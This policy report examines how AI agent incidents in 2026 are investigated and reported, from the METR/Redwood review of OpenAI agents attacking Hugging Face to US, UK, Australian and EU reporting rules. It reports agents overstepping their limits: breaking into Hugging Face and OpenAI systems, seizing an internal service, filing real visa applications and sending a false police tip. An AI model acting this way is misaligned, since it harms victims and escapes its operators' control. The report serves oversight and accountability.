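The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

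OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. As a partial protection, the investigators had the right to describe the terms they worked under and to say whether important information was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

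The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit". OpenAI did explain the dates, saying that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

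But those dates leave out the agents' message boards in May and the events of 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fortune also pointed out the July omission. Some of the agents active that day ran on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI describes the internal model as distinct, with later training that differed from Astra's. METR and Redwood did not examine the July episode, although it involved a model more closely related to a future product than the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

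The evaluators had an interest of their own, because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Other evaluators have a more direct stake. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models for their developers, was involved in some of the 2026 incidents. A contractor in that position may hold records an investigator needs, such as those showing how the test network was set up, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the set-up or the model was at fault.

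The voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face attack was still useful. Outsiders saw unredacted transcripts within days of agreeing terms, and published their findings 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the source. They revised OpenAI's account of the motive. Their report is better evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why, than anything the victim could have assembled. But the public has to rely largely on OpenAI to judge whether it should have stopped its tests in June.

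An investigation like this also requires an invitation, which proposals for compulsory investigation are meant to make unnecessary. The researchers who traced the German wiki posts had no invitation and worked from public traces. OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to their report before seeing it, and that Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it.

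## Which government bodies could investigate?

METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Police, consumer regulators and legislative committees can demand a company's records without its consent, but they rarely employ people who can read an agent's transcript and explain why it acted as it did. Cyber agencies are good at examining break-ins, but they mostly see what the victim shows them. AI institutes have the staff who know the models best, but they depend on agreements with developers for access.

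| Body | Main job | What it can compel | What its staff know | Known record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (US) | Pursuing offenders | Company records, through subpoenas and warrants in criminal cases | Intrusions and tracing suspects | Hugging Face reported the July attack to it |
| CISA (US) | Helping victims and warning others | Action by federal civilian agencies; little from companies so far | Intrusions and network defence | Joint guidance in October; new reporting form in November |
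| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Testing AI models and writing standards | Nothing | AI models | New testing agreements in May; joint guidance in October |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | Learning from major cyber incidents | Nothing | Cyber security | None known; lost all its members in January 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission, FTC (US) | Protecting consumers and competition | Documents and testimony | Company conduct | Industry-wide investigation of AI developers |
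| Senate committees (US) | Oversight and legislation | Documents and witnesses | Varies with staff | Senators' inquiries to OpenAI |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinating federal AI policy | No known power of its own | Draws on member agencies | Told companies to report incidents immediately |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Helping victims and advising on security | No general power over companies | Intrusions and network defence | None known in these cases |
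| AI Security Institute (UK) | Testing AI models | Nothing | AI models | Its own tests caused an incident in July |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Signals intelligence and cyber security | No general power over AI developers | Intrusions and network defence | Could not act on the Medicare breach until OpenAI's notice in September |
| Australian parliamentary committees | Oversight and legislation | Documents and witnesses in Australia | Varies with staff | Hearing on 6 October |

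### How the United States responds to a cyberattack

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (Obama administration, 2016) divides the federal response to cyber incidents into three concurrent lines of work. The FBI leads the "threat response", finding and stopping whoever is behind the attack. The Department of Homeland Security, mainly through CISA, leads the "asset response", helping the victim protect and restore its systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both with information from the intelligence agencies. According to Crowell's *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan*, the lead agencies form a Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident and can bring in other agencies if the circumstances require it.

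These jobs can conflict. A hospital that wipes and rebuilds its machines restores its services sooner but may erase traces that the FBI needs. The directive requires agencies to balance the investigation against public safety and the victim's need to return to normal.

The directive appears to still be in force. The plan that implements it also dates from 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) is a draft update that keeps the same framework but accounts for newer laws and threats. The comment period on the draft has closed, and it is unclear whether CISA has issued a final version.

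The FBI has the strongest powers of the three. Its agents can work with prosecutors to obtain subpoenas and search warrants for a company's records, including the prompts and transcripts that a victim cannot see. But they have to know which company to ask. Hugging Face's own evidence did not identify a developer when it went to the FBI in July.

The FBI also needs a suspected crime. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If an agent broke in on its own, there may be no person who intended that. Investigators would not know this at first, so they could treat the break-in as an ordinary crime and seek warrants. Once they saw from the prompts that nobody had asked for an attack, the case for prosecution would weaken,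 and so would the FBI's reason to spend months finding out why the agent did it.

The Justice Department's stated priorities mostly concern people who misuse AI. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. On 5 November the department announced a task force to coordinate its AI investigations, with members from the FBI. The task force's targets include foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer that lost control of its agents would fit that list only if it had broken a law.

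The new task force can ask department offices to contact it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* warns that this tends to slow investigations. But it may help officials notice when two prosecutors' offices are investigating the same AI agent.

CISA can help a victim work out how an intruder got in, and can warn other organisations about the method. It can give orders to federal civilian agencies, but most companies deal with it voluntarily. CIRCIA would let CISA subpoena a critical-infrastructure organisation that it believes failed to report an incident. The rule that would put the law into effect was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CISA could not ordinarily use the subpoena to get the developer's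 transcripts, because it is meant for getting information from victims.

On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses standard names for attack techniques, to help its analysts connect incidents that look unrelated. The form could help them link several victims of the same AI agent. It would be less useful for showing that the attacker was an AI agent, because agents use much the same techniques as people. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* reports that CISA has gone through significant upheaval, which may limit how many victims it can help at once.

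### The federal centre that tests AI models

The federal government's main testers of AI models work at a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed about the same. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

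In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated theirs. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards for the tests. The agreements also allow testing after release and in classified settings.

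An investigator with access like this could rerun a model under the conditions of an incident, which METR and Redwood could not do. But the published descriptions of the agreements are about testing, and include no right to read a developer's logs or question its staff after an incident.

The centre could not insist on such a right either. Developers give it access voluntarily, and in May it still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump's June order ruled out using any of its provisions to require government licences for AI models. It set up another voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The director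 of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The White House finalised the scheme's framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The centre's leadership has also changed quickly. The administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Developers may hesitate to share sensitive incident records with an office whose leadership and legal footing are this unsettled.

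In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to build AI into the government's incident-response methods. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by NIST and CAISI staff in May 2026, was still outlining the problem. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents.

The practices introduce the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the controls its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and may have no outside victim. The Hugging Face attack would count as both.

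The agencies do not count an action as a control incident if an adversary caused it, for example by planting malicious instructions on a web page that the agent reads. A developer therefore has to rule out an adversary before it can classify an action as a control incident.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers preserve the model's weights, its logs and the tool calls that their systems rejected after an incident. It also recommends giving the victim's responders timelines and transcripts, which Hugging Face lacked in July, and checking findings with a model from outside the family that caused the incident.

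Under the practices, a developer first files any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA and law enforcement. It can then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what the agent did and why. So one attack could be reported to four federal offices. Only the FBI, working with prosecutors, could compel the developer to hand over the underlying transcripts.

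### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

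Its first case arrived within days, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had been testing the model on a practice copy of the form, and that the model found and used the real form when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

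Another Anthropic model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

The task force's leaders responded on 9 October that notification was "not optional" and that companies must disclose incidents immediately. They told Anthropic to be open with the public and help everyone affected. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The demand therefore looks more like political pressure than a legal duty. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the officials who run national intelligence and the FTC may comply anyway.

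At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Michael took on designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120-day deadline for recommendations is counted from that meeting, it falls on 12 February 2027.

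Clayton, the AI czar, said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the new task force was considering mandatory reporting. On 4 November Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised to publish all the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI developers within a week or two, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards, which were still unfinished.

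By then the task force had moved towards incentives for reporting. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, Bloomberg reported that officials at a November meeting had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes similar talks about protecting operators of critical infrastructure. It also says that a 2015 law shielding companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

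Relief from liability could encourage companies to report candidly. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against it. But relief also reduces the pressure to prevent incidents, and a company could report only what it expects outsiders to find.

In early December the task force's work with companies focused on the voluntary accord they had signed in September. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The task force has received a disclosure, made demands and started designing a reporting system, but it has not announced an investigation of its own.

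### The FTC and the Senate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and sworn testimony while it is still deciding whether to sue. It mainly sues over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would not have to prove that anyone meant to break into a computer. It could examine whether a developer's promises about safety matched how its staff responded to warnings.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC normally keeps such investigations confidential, so outsiders may not learn which incidents it is examining unless it sues or settles. Ferguson's two roles could conflict, because the task force he helps lead has urged agencies to go easier on companies that report.

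Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about the limits it had placed on METR and Redwood. A senator's letter has no legal force, but a committee can subpoena records and question executives in public, which is a good way to learn who decided to keep the tests running in June. Senators are less likely to have the staff or time to read 1,300 transcripts.

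### A review board without members

Aviation has permanent investigators who look for causes rather than punish anyone. The closest US equivalent for cyberattacks was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up after a 2021 executive order by President Biden. Its members were government officials and private experts. In 2024 they published a highly critical review of a breach at Microsoft, although they had no power to compel evidence.

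The department dismissed all the members in January 2025. They had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that, according to BISI, compromised at least nine US telecommunications companies. It is unclear whether the department has appointed new members since.

House Republicans have proposed a new board, which suggests they do not expect the old one to do this work. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not enforce rules, and its findings could not make anyone liable. Because the bill concerns cyber incidents, the board might have no authority over a case like the visa applications, where the model used a public form and hacked nothing.

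### The United Kingdom

The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its experts help victims contain serious attacks and advise others on how to avoid them. It is not a regulator or a police force, so the National Crime Agency and local police pursue suspects. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital, the centre could help examine the hospital's network but could not order a developer in California to hand over transcripts.

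The AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has staff who could interpret those transcripts. It tests advanced models, some before release, under arrangements with their developers. Like CAISSI, it cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

The institute has also caused an incident. During its tests in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The count does not measure the harm they did, since one action could be anything from posting a message to entering a server. The incident puts the institute in the same position as OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because its own staff's decisions are at issue.

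Any government body that tests agents risks a test going wrong, including CAISSI, which often works with models whose safeguards developers have reduced or removed. If that happens, the institute should hand its logs to somebody else. The National Cyber Security Centre is the obvious candidate to investigate the network side, but it would need outside help to judge the agents' behaviour, and most of the British government's expertise in that is at the institute.

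### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security centre, could help establish what the agent had accessed in the Medicare breach and close the security gap it had used. By the time OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach, it was too late for the directorate to interrupt the agent.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Parliament held a hearing on 6 October. Its committees can summon witnesses and documents, but they would have trouble enforcing a summons against someone in the United States.

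OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the breach and is working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The company is therefore helping to design the procedure that will apply to it. This may quickly produce a workable one, but the government would be wise to set the time limit for reporting itself.

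Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for investigations that look for causes without assigning blame. A Cyber Incident Review Board can ask organisations involved in an incident for information, and can require documents from some of them if they refuse, which is more than the American board could do. It is uncertain how far this power reaches a developer that keeps its records overseas.

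### Who would lead

In the United States, the 2016 directive determines who leads the response to a cyberattack, even if an AI agent carried it out. The FBI would look for whoever was responsible, CISA would help the victim, and CAISSI could join the Unified Coordination Group if the others invited it. Clayton would have two roles, because his office leads the intelligence work and he also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

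No one has the job of finding out why the model acted as it did. The FBI could obtain the transcripts, and CAISI could interpret them and test the model, but it has no standing duty to do this for the FBI. In Britain and Australia, cyber agencies and police would take charge of a break-in, but neither country has named a lead for investigating the model.

The gap is wider when an agent does something harmful without hacking anything. Hoefer notes that the Super Intelligence Force is looking at many kinds of incidents, while the October practices deal with agents that breach their operators' controls. Neither provides an investigator. Philadelphia's police could investigate the false homicide tip themselves, but no federal office is known to be responsible for helping them read the model's transcripts.

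## When must the victim of a cyberattack report it?

Most private organisations in the United States do not have to tell CISA about a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. CIRCIA, which Congress passed in March 2022, would require critical-infrastructure organisations to report one within 72 hours, but its reporting duties begin only when a final rule from CISA takes effect.

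The U.S. Code gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and then its own targets of May and September 2026. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding, which postponed a series of public meetings from spring to June.

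CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. Such a review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so this one could last until 30 December. The final rule will set when the duties begin, which National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects to be in early 2027.

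Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The statute fixes the two main deadlines, but most other details below come from the 2024 proposal and may change in the final rule.

### Who would have to report

CIRCIA applies to organisations in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including energy, health care, finance, water and information technology. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover organisations in these sectors that are too large to count as small businesses under federal standards. It would also cover smaller organisations that meet sector-specific criteria, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, school districts with at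 least 1,000 students, and local governments with at least 50,000 residents.

CISA estimated that the proposal would cover 316,244 organisations. The largest group under the sector criteria is about 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, who already report incidents to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

### What makes an incident substantial

A covered organisation would have to report only a "substantial" cyber incident. Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any of these:

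- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another company that manages its systems or hosts its data, or its supply chain

The incident must actually jeopardise a system or the information on it, so a near miss does not count. The proposal also excludes tests the system's owner requested, lawful government activity, and mere threats to disrupt a system to extort money.

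In the hospital example, the strange commands in the network logs would not by themselves require a report. The hospital would have to report them if they had shut down its booking system or exposed a large number of patient records. If the intruder had come in through the hospital's cloud provider, however, the hospital would have to report unauthorised access even without such harm. Whether it must report the same commands can therefore depend on the route the agent took, which the hospital may not know in the first days.

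### The deadlines for reporting

The organisation must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred. The U.S. Code bars CISA from setting a shorter deadline for this report, so only Congress could shorten it.

The first report must describe the affected systems, the dates, the damage, the security flaws the intruder used and the defences in place. It must also include a sample of any malicious software the organisation has, and identifying information about anyone it reasonably believes was responsible. The organisation only has to provide information that is available. If it does not know who attacked it, it must still report on time but can leave that part blank.

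If substantial new information becomes available, the organisation must "promptly" send a supplemental report, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. In the hospital example, the first report would be due on Tuesday 9 June, and the hospital would have to send a supplement when it learned on Wednesday that a company's AI agent had run the commands.

An organisation that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident. This separate deadline runs from the payment, so the organisation knows exactly when it starts. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, where the agents are not known to have demanded money.

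CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours and immediately check whether the incident is part of a continuing threat. If it is, CISA must quickly send out warnings that do not identify the victim. Any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must also share it with CISA within 24 hours, according to the U.S. Code. If a victim and CISA both took all the time they are allowed, other agencies would hear about an attack four days after the victim reasonably believed it had happened.

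### Keeping records and answering CISA

Under the proposal, a covered organisation must start preserving evidence once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and keep it for at least two years after its last required report. The evidence includes relevant logs, copies of malicious software, images of affected machines and any forensic reports. The organisation does not have to create records it never had, so a hospital with poor logging could comply and still have little evidence to give an investigator.

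This duty would preserve only the evidence held by the victim. The developer is not the one reporting, so it could delete its prompts and transcripts under its normal retention policy while the hospital kept its records for two years.

If CISA has reason to believe that an organisation failed to report, for example because of a news article, it can ask the organisation for information. If it receives no adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt. State and local governments are exempt from these powers, although the proposal would require many of them to report.

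The U.S. Code gives organisations a reason to report before CISA asks. Regulators generally cannot take action against an organisation using information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena does not have this protection, and CISA's director can pass it to prosecutors or regulators if it suggests grounds for a case.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

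The organisation that "experiences" the incident must report it. Under the proposal, an incident that causes substantial damage or disruption counts "regardless of cause", so a hospital shut down by an AI agent would have to report it just as it would an attack by a criminal group. CIRCIA does not require the developer to report merely because its agent carried out the attack.

A developer can still be a covered entity itself. The largest AI laboratories are far too big to be small businesses, so they would very probably qualify if CISA places them in the information technology sector. The proposal also covers technology companies of any size that knowingly supply the federal government or maintain certain software, such as programs with privileged access to computing resources. A laboratory that qualifies would have to report incidents that happen to its own systems.

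This could matter when agents attack the company that runs them. OpenAI had to take an internal service offline on 5 July because agents had gained control of it. If CIRCIA had been in effect, if OpenAI was a covered entity and its staff had recognised a substantial incident that day, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

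OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report. The agents were its own and were taking a test it had set, and the proposal excludes activity carried out in good faith at the owner's specific request. But OpenAI had asked for a test of hacking skills, and nobody had asked the agents to take over the service. CISA seems to have written the exclusion for hired security testers, since the wording fits them much better than it fits an agent that exceeds its instructions. CISA could usefully settle the question in the final rule.

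The proposal's coverage of Hugging Face is less certain than its coverage of OpenAI. Hugging Face could qualify by exceeding the small-business limit for its industry, which is based on revenue or number of employees. It could also qualify at any size if it supplies the federal government, or if the software it maintains for running AI models has the kind of access the proposal describes. Hugging Face is plausibly covered, but that depends on facts about its business and on the final criteria.

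If the rule had covered Hugging Face in July, the incident would almost certainly have counted as substantial, since the agents took credentials and private code. If Hugging Face had reasonable grounds to believe this when it detected the attack on about 11 July, its report would have been due on 14 July, two days before it told the public. CISA could then have warned other companies about the methods and network addresses used in the attack. The report could not have named OpenAI, so Hugging Face would have had to do that in a supplement after 20 July.

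The threshold may leave out incidents like those at the Australian agencies, where OpenAI says its agents saw no individual records. If an agent did the same to a state health department in the US, the department might conclude that it had suffered no substantial loss or disruption. It would then have nothing to report, even though the agent had got past its controls.

### Does CISA's form ask about AI?

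Mascellino reports that victims use the form CISA introduced in November to say whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. Neither he nor MeriTalk mentions a question about AI, so the form may not have one. A victim that suspects an AI agent was involved could presumably say so in its description, but CISA would find it harder to find and count such cases if each victim describes them differently.

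CISA could fix this without writing another rule. Its 2024 proposal would require reports to include specified information and anything else that CISA's web form requires, so CISA could add a question to the form about whether the victim suspects that an autonomous AI system was involved. Many victims would have to answer "unknown" at first, but the question would prompt them to look for signs such as thousands of commands in a few hours, and to update their answer if a developer contacted them.

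The form is voluntary for private organisations. In its announcement, CISA did not mention CIRCIA or say whether it would use the same form once the rule takes effect.

### Deadlines already in force elsewhere

Some victims of cyberattacks already face reporting deadlines under other laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive sets minimum security and reporting rules for organisations in important sectors, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. A US securities rule requires victims to report publicly because it is meant to inform investors.

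| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical-infrastructure organisations | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Not in effect; final rule apparently unpublished |
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in important sectors | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice; final report one month after that notice | In force through national laws |
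| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Awareness of a breach of that data | 72 hours where feasible | In force |
| Securities rule (US) | Companies listed on US exchanges | The company's finding that the incident is material | Four business days | In force |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Awareness of the incident | 72 hours | In force |
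| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | The same kinds of organisation, plus data centres and more IT suppliers | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one | Introduced in November 2025; passage unconfirmed |

These laws also require the victim to report, and the deadlines are the same whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. NIS2 has the shortest first deadline, 24 hours for an early warning. The organisation must state in the warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, so a European hospital can report a suspicion on the first day and leave the cause for the final report. CIRCIA has no equivalent of this warning.

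The GDPR would be of little use if an agent entered a system that held no personal data. Reporting under the securities rule can take much longer than four business days, because a company first needs time to decide whether the incident is material. Companies must not delay that decision unreasonably, but the rule sets no fixed deadline for it.

The UK bill would bring British law closer to NIS2. Reports of an attack would go at the same time to the National Cyber Security Centre and to the sector's regulator, which has the power to penalise the victim.

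### Would so many reports overwhelm CISA?

Industry's main objection is that the proposal asks too many organisations for too much information too soon. According to Fein and colleagues, several participants at CISA's meetings in June 2026 said that the definition of a covered incident would lead companies to over-report and flood the agency with low-value information. The definition covers any substantial incident at a covered organisation, even if the affected system has nothing to do with critical infrastructure, so a power company might have to report an attack that disrupted only its billing.

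CISA expected to receive 210,525 reports by 2033. If reporting had begun in 2026, that would have been about 26,000 a year, or roughly 70 a day. CISA would have to check each one immediately for signs of a continuing threat. It estimated that the programme would cost the government $1.2 billion and industry $1.4 billion over 11 years.

Participants also complained about how much they would have to report within 72 hours. The people who know most about an attack are usually trying to stop it during those three days, and describing the network to CISA would take time away from that work. Some participants added that the reports would gather sensitive details about many companies' defences in one place, creating a target for hackers.

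Overlapping rules add to the burden, as more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect when CISA wrote its proposal. A company can skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially the same information to another agency within a similar time, but only if CISA has an agreement with that agency. The proposal did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft rules "not good" and said Congress had wanted a single reporting system, not an additional one.

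CISA responded that early reports let it send help to victims, spot trends across sectors and warn other potential victims. It answered concerns about the burden by pointing to supplemental reports, which let a company that knows little after 72 hours file what it has and add the rest later. CISA did not promise to narrow the definitions, but it repeatedly asked critics for specific wording. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

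The objection is stronger against the length of the first report than against the 72-hour deadline. A short notice listing the affected systems, the suspected method and a contact would take responders little time and give CISA enough information to issue a warning. Fein and colleagues think CISA's replies suggest that it may require less information in the report but keep the deadline.

Narrowing the definition of an incident would be riskier when AI agents are involved. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of events that may mostly have been too small to count as substantial, and a hundred separate reports of "agent spam" would waste CISA's time. But a pattern of small intrusions by the same agents can be an early sign of a larger one, and each victim sees only its own part. If CISA raises the threshold to reduce the number of reports, it will depend more on voluntary reports to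 detect these patterns.

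## When must an AI provider report a serious incident in the European Union?

The EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the AI and offers it under its own name, to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems and sets maximum reporting times of 2, 10 or 15 days. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, called models "with systemic risk" in the Act, and requires only that they report "without undue delay". As of early December 2026, Article 55 applies and the Commission can enforce it. Article 73 also formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

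An AI system is high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The agent in the hospital example was a general-purpose tool working on an unrelated task, so Article 73 would probably never require a report on it. Article 55 might require one if the agent ran on one of the most capable models and the harm was serious enough.

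### The deadlines for high-risk systems

Under Article 73, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. This is the national office that checks whether products comply with EU law. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if the 15-day limit has not passed.

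A provider must generally report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. If somebody has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

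The reporting period can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and a patient dies on 1 June after the system ranks the call too low. The service realises this on 4 June and tells the provider on 10 June. The report is due by 20 June if the 10 days run from the provider's awareness, but by 14 June if they run from the ambulance service's, which leaves the provider four days. Under Article 73, the deployer's awareness counts "where applicable", but the article does not specify when that is.

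A provider that needs to file quickly can submit an incomplete report first, but must follow it with a complete one. After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so an authority that wants to examine the original system has to act quickly.

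The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and must immediately tell the Commission about the incident. If the provider and the authority both took their full time, the authority would act 22 days after the provider became aware of an ordinary serious incident, or nine days after it became aware of a disruption of critical infrastructure.

When a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Device law has its own procedure for reporting deaths and injuries.

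### Whether Article 73 applies yet

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026.

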